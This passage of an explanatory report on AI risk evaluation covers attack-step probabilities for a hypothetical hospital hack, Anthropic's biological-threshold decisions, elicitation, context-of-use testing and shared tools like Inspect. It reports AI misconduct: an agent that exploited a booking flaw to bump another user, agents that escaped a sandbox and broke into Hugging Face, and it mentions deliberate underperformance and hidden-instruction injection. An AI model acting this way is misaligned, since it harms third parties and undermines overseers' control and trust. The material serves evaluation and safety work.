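An evaluator can split the hospital attack into three steps and estimate the criminal group's chance of completing each one. These numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Chance of the whole attack if only this step became certain |
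|---|---|---|---|
| Get a copy of the remote-access software to study | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Find and exploit an unknown flaw | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Reach the patient records and lock them before staff react | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Whole attack | 0.09 | 0.27 | |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its three steps, or 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. If the model raises the chance of finding a flaw from 0.2 to 0.6 while the other two stay the same, the chance of the whole attack triples to 0.27.

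Finding a flaw is the bottleneck, the step at which the group is most likely to fail. A model that made a step certain to succeed would multiply the group's overall chance of success by 1/p, where p is the step's original chance. That is a factor of 5 for finding a flaw, 2 for locking the records and only 1.1 for getting the software. A developer with time for one good test should therefore test the model's ability to find flaws.

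The evaluator can also use this calculation to set an alarm threshold. If management will accept an overall chance of at most 0.15, the chance of finding a flaw can be at most 0.15 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.33. Once the model has raised the chance of finding a flaw to 0.6, locking the records becomes the hardest step, and the next test should cover it.

Multiplying the chances assumes that success at one step does not change the chances at the next, but real steps are usually linked. A group that can find an unknown flaw unaided is probably also good at moving through a network, so its chance at the last step might be 0.8 instead of 0.5. With the model's help, weaker groups would get past the flaw and then fail at the records, so the tripling would overstate the effect. The tripling can also understate the effect, because a model that finds flaws well will probably help with the records too.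 If it raises the chance at that step to 0.7, the overall chance becomes 0.38.

Developers rarely know these probabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had limited understanding of who might build biological weapons and which capabilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Even a rough breakdown into steps helps, because the team must say which step it thinks is holding attackers back.

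### Ruling out a threshold

A developer can't attack a hospital or build a weapon to see whether its model would help, but it can test the model on an easier stand-in task. A model that can find flaws in a million lines of hospital software should also be able to find them in small programs. If the model fails on the small programs, the developer can conclude that the model couldn't help with the real attack.

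The argument works only when the model fails the stand-in, since a model that passes may still fail at the real task. Even a failure supports the conclusion only under two conditions. The real attack must require the skill, which it doesn't if the group can buy stolen passwords. The model must also have failed because it lacked the ability, rather than because of a poor prompt, a broken tool, too little time or deliberate underperformance.

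Once a model passes the stand-in tests, the developer can no longer argue this way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. The model had also roughly reached the thresholds Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out that it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic still ruled this out, mainly because of staff impressions and a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could fully automate the job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identified the survey as the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that formal tests were no longer good enough to reveal much.

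### Anthropic's biology decisions, 2025 to 2026

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 met it, but its policy required stronger protections for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold. The company now calls the chemical and biological part of this threshold CB-1 and treats its recent leading models as having crossed it.

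The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has repeatedly concluded that its models fall short of it. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 fell short because, in a trial with experts, the model still made critical errors that led to unworkable laboratory protocols. But the company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the threshold. That month it adopted a new version of its policy, which put less weight on deciding whether a model had reached a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk.

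In April 2026 the threshold, by then called CB-2, covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, since they make scientists more productive in general. It applied a stricter reading, roughly the help a group would get from constant access to a world-leading expert, and said that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated CB-2, which now covers models that can stand in for the scarce specialists whose absence is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic found the threshold uncrossed both before and after the change, but the later finding used a somewhat different criterion.

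By September most of the stand-ins had fallen. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives these results for Mythos 5.1, with the score that the company had decided to treat as notable for each test:

| Test | Threshold | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on obtaining a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
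| Designing DNA fragments that pass a supplier's screening | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work | CB-2 | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Passed on both parts |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

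The one clear failure, on the DNA test, is weak evidence because the test's grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. Anthropic intends to drop the test for this reason.

The company therefore based its CB-2 decision largely on what people found when they worked with the model. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it 0. No expert rated it as comparable to a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas, presented guesses as firm figures, and reassured users about real obstacles until someone challenged it.

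An exercise on crop disease gave a less comforting result. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered fungus. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist. The graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and the best team without a specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The plant disease specialists did, however, notice some technical problems that the model had missed.

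*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the decision depends on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of this risk. The three chemists disagreed so widely that a fourth could easily change the overall result.

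To avoid refusals, the testers mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which Anthropic had not trained to turn down harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found are somewhat worse in that version than in the final one. Because the CB-2 decision is based on those weaknesses, the company accepted that this modestly reduced its confidence in the decision. It also restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology skills, which the decision alone would not have required.

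Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a biological problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

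Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Scores rise a little with each model, and each rise looks too small to matter. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and he is not convinced that these tests would catch that in advance. The hospital example shows how this could happen, because if a model suddenly gets better at the bottleneck step, the danger can triple while scores on every other step stay the same. Setting an alarm level for the bottleneck beforehand would address part of his complaint, but it would not help if the jump came from a new technique that no evaluator had tried.

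### How evaluators draw out a capability

Evaluators usually begin with the prompt. They run a few tasks, read the failures, and reword instructions that the model misunderstood. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote new prompts to address the kinds of failure it had seen. The gains can be small. When Anthropic prompted Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and write its own tests before attempting a programming problem, the model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

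If a developer tests a model's capabilities and safeguards together, refusals can be mistaken for lack of skill. A helpful-only version of the model shows what it could do for an attacker who had got past the safeguards. The developer then tests separately how hard the safeguards are to get past.

Tools and the surrounding software, called a harness, often matter more than the wording of the prompt. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The model solved 57.5% of them with a standard harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental harness as with the usual one.

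Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task takes more work, but it may bring out skills that no prompt can, and an attacker who has the weights can do it too.

Many developers have said little about elicitation. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods. The institute found none reported by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done the work without reporting it, but without those reports outsiders cannot tell whether a low score means that a model lacks a capability or that its developer did too little to elicit it.

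### Larger computing budgets

An evaluator can also let the model think for longer, take more steps or make more attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at its lowest effort setting, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at the maximum.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break completely. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with enough money could raise the budget without any technical skill.

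If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator has not found the model's limit and can only rule out attackers with smaller budgets. A graph of score against budget would show readers whether scores had levelled off, which a single score can't show.

The outside review of Mythos 5.1 asked for results of this kind on the RNA task. Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and asked human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The review estimated, from token prices and scientists' wages, that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a longer version, with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. But Anthropic changed the budget and the reading material together, so the result doesn't show how much the budget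 contributed.

A higher effort setting does not always raise a model's score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at its high setting and 59.5% at the maximum. An evaluator looking for the worst case therefore has to try several settings, not just the highest.

### How hard the EU Code requires developers to try

Nobody can try every prompt, tool and budget, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, ties the minimum effort to the risk scenario. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the scenario's "misuse actors", and must match the tools and software they expect people to use with the model.

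For the hospital scenario, this means giving the model whatever an unskilled criminal group could get, such as a free hacking agent from the internet and a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens. If the scenario involved a state intelligence agency, the evaluators would have to build custom tools and spend far more. They would also have to fine-tune the model if the agency could obtain its weights.

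A weakness of the rule is that developers write their own scenarios. A company whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers has a lower standard to meet, although the separate requirement for state-of-the-art methods limits how low that standard can be. Appendix 3.4 of the Code also requires enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

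### Comparability and overfitting

Critics of maximal elicitation object that it makes scores impossible to compare. If one team spends a month tuning prompts for its model and another spends a day, the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in effort. The two GPT-5.2-Codex scores differ by seven points for this kind of reason.

In guidance published in July 2026, NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes how a model produces answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same only if that suits the purpose, since evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that works badly with it. A buyer comparing products may want identical conditions, while a developer ruling out a catastrophe needs each model's best performance.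 A team that has the resources could report both.

For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any version of the model saved during training. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Erring high is sensible when the aim is to rule out danger, but it makes the scores less useful for judging how much one model improves on another.

Overfitting is a related problem. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 10 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. There is about a 62% chance that at least one prompt will score 60% or more by luck. If the team reports that score, it will raise a false alarm. Tuning can also hide a danger if the team settles on a prompt that suits those 10 tasks but does badly on others.

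The remedy is to tune on some tasks and report results on others. NAAIMES recommends dividing them into three sets with no overlap, an approach it takes from the UK institute:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts, tools and settings |
| Final test | 20–30% of items | One reported run, after all tuning has stopped |

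Evaluators should not look at the final set while they tune, and they should record both the settings they kept and those they rejected. The percentages are a rule of thumb. A team with thousands of items can use a much smaller share for tuning, because the number of items it tunes on matters more than the percentage.

Splitting tasks this way makes the results of small risk evaluations much less precise. If the hospital team divides its 40 tasks into 3 for exploring, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final test, and the model solves 3 of the 9, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%. The team would have to build hundreds more tasks to keep the sets separate and still distinguish a 30% success rate from the 40% alarm threshold.

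## The view that evaluations should be tied to a context of use

Whether a general-purpose model's output harms anyone depends on the product built around the model, the tools that product can use, and the people who rely on it. Some researchers and public bodies therefore hold that risk is a property of a system in use, and that a score for the model alone is weak evidence of that risk. They want evaluators to state the context of use first and then test under conditions that resemble it.

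The risk score of a model tested on its own can overstate or understate the risk of a product that uses it. The product may be much safer than the score suggests if a company filters the model's answers and keeps the model away from customer data, or far more dangerous if the company connects the model to its payment system and lets it act without approval.

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, recommend that companies test each product's own workflows before release and while customers are using it. They give the example of Devin, an early coding agent that did well on the programming benchmark SWE-bench but performed unevenly when people tried it out. Both run organisations that do this kind of testing, so they stand to benefit from the recommendation. Devin was less capable than its score suggested, but risk evaluators have more to fear from a product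 that can cause harm its model's score did not indicate.

### From the model to society

The usual account of the levels of testing comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. *Branching Out* (2025), by Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, describes it as having three layers: the capability tests that evaluators already ran, people's interactions with AI, and effects on wider systems. Singapore's testing programme also separates the model from the product built on it, which makes four levels.

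For example, evaluators could study false advice about vaccines at four levels. To test the model, an evaluator asks it 500 questions and counts the false answers. To test a product, the evaluator puts the same questions to a pharmacy's app, which adds a search tool and a filter. To study the effect on people, researchers give the app to parents and record which false answers they believe. To study the effect on society, researchers would have to find out whether vaccination rates fell where many people used the app. They could do this only after release, and a fall could have many other causes.

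An app that does better than another at one level of evaluation can do worse at the next. Suppose one app gives false answers to 5% of questions, but hedges so much that users believe only a fifth of those answers. A second app gives false answers to 2% of questions, but sounds so certain that users believe four fifths of those answers. Users of the first app form a false belief after 1% of questions, and users of the second after 1.6%, so the second app does more harm even though it gives fewer false answers.

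Even a perfect test of one product misses some risks to its users. Ng Cher Pong heads the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind Singapore's programme. In October 2026 he said that some risks could not be managed by testing AI applications one at a time, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. Criminals could use another AI agent to attack a hospital that had thoroughly tested its own.

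### What a scope statement contains

A scope statement is a short description of the context that an evaluation covers. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, NAAIMES asks evaluators to specify what a test covers and what it leaves out. It also asks them to match prompts, interaction style and task difficulty to real use as far as practical.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the technical details needed to describe an evaluation's context: the model's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, whether the evaluator used a raw interface or a finished assistant, and the model's settings, tools, and token or query budget. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines context more broadly to include users, their goals, and their social, cultural and organisational surroundings. For a risk evaluation,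 the description also needs to cover safeguards, likely misuse and the harms counted.

The table gives scope statements for one model in two products, followed by the test that each one leads to. (The products and numbers are invented.)

| | A shop's customer chatbot | A coding agent with access to a hospital's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model and budget | Same model and version; 2,000 tokens per reply | Same model and version; 2 million tokens per job |
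| Users | Anyone who visits the website, including children | Six programmers on the hospital's staff |
| Task | Answer questions about orders, returns and products | Fix faults in the appointment and patient-record software |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the customer's own orders; issues refunds up to €50 | Edits code; runs commands; can open and change patient records to reproduce faults |
| Safeguards | Content filter; handover to staff | A programmer approves each software update; a log keeps every command |
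| Languages | English and Polish | English, Java and SQL |
| Likely misuse | Customers talk it into refunds or ask for other people's addresses | An outsider hides instructions in a fault report; a thief uses a programmer's account |
| Harms counted | Wrong advice, undeserved refunds, leaked addresses, abusive replies | Leaked, altered or deleted patient records; new security flaws |
| Not covered | Voice calls; other languages; help with weapons, which the model's developer tests | Other hospitals; wider permissions; later versions of the model |
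| **Test tasks** | 1,000 simulated conversations, a third with a customer who tries to cheat | 300 repair jobs in a copy of the hospital's systems with invented patients, a third with hidden instructions |
| **Metric** | Share of conversations with each kind of harm | Share of jobs with any unauthorised action, even if the repair works |
| **Passing level** | Wrong advice in at most 1% of conversations; no leaked addresses | No unauthorised actions |

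If the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate of wrong advice means about 200 mistakes, which the shop's staff can correct. The hospital can't accept that rate, because if its agent does 400 jobs a month, 1% would mean four incidents, any of which might expose or damage patient records.

Even a perfect test result would not reassure the hospital much. If a system has no failures in n independent runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 jobs without a failure, that limit is 1%, or four unauthorised actions a month. To lower the limit to one a year, the hospital would need about 14,400 jobs without a failure. The hospital would do better to remove the agent's access to live records and then test whether the agent can get around that restriction.

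The same behaviour can also count as a success in one setting and a failure in the other. The chatbot serves the customer well by trying two other ways to look up an order it can't find, but the coding agent fails the test if it tries two other ways into a locked folder. Neither organisation could learn what it needs to know from a general score for persistence.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tested the same applications at several levels in a programme called ARIA, which it launched in 2024. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether an application can do what its makers claim, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people ordinarily use it. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications.

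Each application did one or more of three jobs, and each job had a rule. A TV guide had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to stick to facts. NIST chose these harmless jobs as stand-ins for riskier ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. For model testing, NIST used a short script of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, and in field testing, people planned their own meal or trip. Annotators then read the dialogues, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

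Greenberg and colleagues turned ratings from 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and the annotators of 196 sessions into risk scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and the overall score is the highest of the three.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
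| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the applications, because each had a different task and the scores have no margins of error. But each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. If NIST had used only scripted prompts, it would have rated the travel planner and the TV guide as safer than the tests with people suggested, and the meal planner as much riskier.

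Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that the annotators saw, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. Missed faults can explain only part of the gap, because the field-testing score averages the users' rating (2.03) with the annotators' rating of the field dialogues (3.56), and even the annotators' rating is far below the 6.30 for the scripted prompts. The script had only eight prompts, all about one Fourth of July barbecue, so a few bad answers could have produced the high score.

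Field testers were imperfect judges too. The typical tester reported no spoilers from the TV guide, but annotators recorded some violations of its rules in field dialogues. Some of these may have been cases where the guide withheld harmless information, which also broke the rules. A person who hasn't seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler. In 111 of 964 judgements across the whole pilot, the annotators themselves could not determine whether an application had broken its rules.

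The pilot had too few people and prompts to show which kind of test best predicts harm. The stand-ins also need checking, since an application that withholds a plot twist from a volunteer might still reveal a virus protocol to a determined attacker.

### Singapore's pilot and starter kits

In February 2025, IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI applications, including hospitals, banks and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each organisation chose the risks that mattered most in its own setting, and the metrics were based on those risks. For a tool that screens job candidates, the metric compared outcomes by sex and race. For Changi Airport's chatbot, it was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

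At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care for each patient. A standard measure of summary quality may give every fact equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps (growths in the bowel) in a colonoscopy report could make the whole summary unacceptable. The testing firm, Softserve, added a separate check of the key facts. It also ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the application should have recommended.

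The testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications, to check for general risks such as toxic content. They simulated unusual cases for ten applications and tested nine with data specific to the application. They had trouble finding or creating suitable data for 13 applications, and most testers used only a few hundred cases.

A few hundred cases are too few to find rare failures. To have 99.99% confidence of seeing a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI states that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once.

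IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show whether companies' custom tests found dangers that a benchmark would have missed. It is still useful evidence of how companies test applications. The two bodies replaced the pilot with a permanent programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance that draws on the pilot. Its three steps are to choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, test the application and then its components, and compare the results with the pass marks. The kit covers five risks, which are inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to malicious prompts. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these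 but offers none for bias or data leaks, which depend on the decisions an application makes and the data it can reach.

IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis app needs to be more accurate than one that handles customer enquiries. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, so a company could choose one that its product already meets. The kit mainly covers everyday harms. It gives a bank or a shop a way to start testing, but its five risks would be little help to a developer worried about biological weapons.

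Testing firms do not always adapt their tests to the application. Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, says in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many may simply run public datasets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. The article covers an AI Verify Foundation plan to accredit testers, partly against the starter kit. Leung has a commercial interest in this criticism because Vulcan sells customised testing.

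In October 2026 IMDA launched a second kit, for AI agents. Testers check whether an agent reached the right outcome, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes a case in Australia where a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A grader that checked only whether the class was booked could have given the agent full marks.

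### Tests in the open world

Other researchers test agents outside simulated environments. A 2026 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues discusses open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts long, messy tasks in real settings. NAAIMES calls this an emerging field and excludes it from its guidance on automated tests.

An open-world test avoids the question of how well a sandbox imitates the world, at least for the task being tested. But evaluators can run only a few such tests, and they can't reset the world to repeat one under the same conditions. An agent can also do real damage. The Straits Times notes that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete a task. Open-world tests are therefore least suitable for the most dangerous contexts. A hospital, for example, could not responsibly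 test a coding agent on live patient records.

### Context in the EU Code

The EU Code applies to model developers, who often don't know exactly where their models will be used. According to a recital in the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the chapter covers models and not AI systems. Under the recital, developers should still consider the system's architecture, its other software and the computing power available to the running model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, partly because these can change how well the safeguards work.

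Appendix 3.2, which sets the minimum effort for elicitation, also requires developers to match the "expected use context". Developers can base this expectation on the products that they or others plan to build or are considering building on the model. They can also base it on products that already use similar models, if they know of those products and can't rule out a similar use of their own model.

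If a developer knows that hospitals use a rival's model as a coding agent, it can't test its own similar model only as a chatbot unless it can rule out that hospitals will use it the same way. However, a developer that knows little about how people use its rivals' models has fewer uses that its tests must cover.

The chapter also lists features of the context that can create risk, including the release strategy, the amount of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the environment. A developer can estimate some of these, but only the hospital knows exactly which of its systems the agent can reach. The hospital usually can't test a version of the model without safeguards. Each would need a scope statement from the other to know which risks remain untested.

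### Too many contexts and too much variance

A general-purpose model has too many contexts of use to list. For example, 20 groups of users, 30 tasks, 10 sets of tools and 5 languages make 30,000 combinations. A model with openly published weights has no fixed context, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards and connect it to any tools.

Testing in context also makes results noisier. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel objects that widening the scope of a test from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance at each step.

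Suppose the standard deviation of a score is 3 percentage points across runs, 4 across choices of software around the model, and 12 across users. If these sources of variation are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13 points. One run with one user would not be enough to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 40%.

Defenders of testing in context can reply that users differ in the real world too, so a test without users only hides that variation. Testing with 36 users instead of one also cuts the users' contribution to the error in the average from 12 points to 2 (12 ÷ √36). A scope statement that limits the test to particular software removes the 4 points that come from differences in software, but the result then applies only to that software. Similarly, a good result at one hospital may not hold at the next. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit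 that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to learn anything from a test beyond the specific settings in which evaluators ran it.

Evaluators can shorten the list of contexts by grouping uses that share tools and permissions. One group could hold products that only write text, such as recipe assistants and homework helpers. A second could hold products that read private data, a third those that act with a person's approval, and a fourth those that act alone. Evaluators would then need four sets of tests instead of 30,000, plus extra tests for products with unusual users, such as the children who use homework helpers.

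Evaluators can also test the most permissive setting, with every plausible tool and no safeguards. If the model can't break into a network under those conditions, it probably can't do it when deployed as a shop's chatbot. The same test suits open-weight models because it reproduces what someone who downloads the model could do, and supporters of worst-case testing would agree.

But the inference fails for harms that don't depend on tools. A model may give more false medical advice without a search tool than with one, and a chatbot with no tools can encourage a lonely teenager to self-harm. Evaluators have to test for those harms in the products where they could occur.

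For uses that nobody foresaw, developers and their customers have to rely on monitoring after release. Signatories of the EU Code must monitor their models continuously and assess them in more depth when the results or a serious incident warrant it. IMDA's starter kit also includes monitoring and retesting. Monitoring works best when customers reach a model through the developer's own service, where the developer can observe use and restrict access. It works much less well for open-weight models, because the developer sees little of what people do with their copies.

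The organisation that uses a product can also monitor it. The hospital might discover that its programmers have begun letting the coding agent install updates overnight without approval. The safeguards entry in its scope statement would then be wrong, and the hospital would need to test the agent again under the new arrangement.

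## The view that evaluation tools should be shared public infrastructure

Any organisation that tests an AI model needs software to send it tasks, run its tools, mark its answers and keep records, and for years most of them wrote that software themselves. Public institutes, academic coalitions and standards bodies want evaluators to share it instead, along with collections of tasks, a common format for results and written guidance. They argue that teams working alone repeat each other's mistakes, and that companies too small to build their own tools do not test at all.

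### One model, three scores

A 2023 dispute over MMLU, the general knowledge exam, greatly strengthened the case for shared evaluation tools. Meta had reported that its model LLaMA-65B answered about 64% of the questions correctly, but the same model scored 49% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) traced the gap to the software. Three groups had each written a program to run the same questions: the exam's creators at Berkeley, a Stanford team with a framework called HELM, and the nonprofit EleutherAI with its LM Evaluation Harness. The programs' prompts differed slightly. The Harness, for example, left out the line naming the question's subject.

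The programs also determined the model's answer differently. The original program compared only the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model assigned a higher probability to some other word. HELM had the model generate text and gave credit only if it wrote the correct letter. The Harness calculated the probability the model assigned to the full text of each option.

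Under the Harness method, a long answer can score lower than a short one even when the model gives each of its tokens a higher probability, because the program multiplies the probabilities together. Suppose the right answer has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, for a total of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. A wrong answer with three tokens at 0.6 each gets 0.6³, or about 0.22, so the program selects it instead. A programmer can choose to correct for length, but the correction isn't automatic.

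| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked third with two of the programs and first with the Harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored seven points higher with the Harness than with the other two, where it did little better than guessing. A regulator with an alarm threshold of 60% would have stopped LLaMA-65B or let it through depending on which program the developer used.

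Volunteers then rewrote the Harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. But scores for other models still disagreed. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who gave a Gemini model five worked examples and got 65.22%, while Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% with the same number of examples. CRFM, which maintains HELM and so has a stake in the matter, complained that developers disclosed too little about their prompts and did not use open frameworks.

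### How a framework runs a task

An evaluation framework is software that sends tasks to a model, runs its tools, scores its answers and keeps logs. *Inspect*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is free and widely used. Its guide includes an example much like the hospital cyber test, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The whole example is defined in about 20 lines of code.

The dataset is a file with one record per task. For the hospital test, each of the 40 records would contain the model's instructions, the secret string, and a reference to the program with the planted flaw.

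The solver is whatever turns the instructions into an answer. It can be a single prompt, but in this example it is an agent in which the model repeatedly decides what to do, runs a command and reads the result. The agent has a command line and a to-do list as tools, and it can submit up to three answers.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, here a Docker container, which behaves like a small separate computer. Inspect starts a new container for each task, so a model that wrecks one can't affect the next task.

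The grader checks only whether the secret string appears somewhere in the answer. This works well for a long random string, but if the secret were a four-digit PIN, a model could pass by printing all 10,000 possibilities.

Finally, Inspect logs the prompts, commands, outputs, settings and scores. If the team later finds that its grader rejected correct strings, it can fix the grader and rescore the logged outputs without rerunning the model.

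Because the parts are separate, the team can replace any of them and keep the rest. It can run the same 40 tasks on a rival's model by changing one setting, or give the same model a better agent. An outsider who reads the definition can also see choices that a report might omit, such as how many answers the model is allowed. A second team that allows one answer instead of three is running a harder test, even if both tests have the same name.

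Building all this alone takes a lot of work, even for specialists. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then replaced its own software with it. According to UK AISI, which makes Inspect, Apollo said it would have needed months to build some of the tool's features, such as secure sandboxes for agents. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. Other teams might not save as much time as Apollo, which is only one satisfied user quoted by the tool's maker, but a small company would presumably find the work harder than Apollo did.

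### Ready-made tests and who checks them

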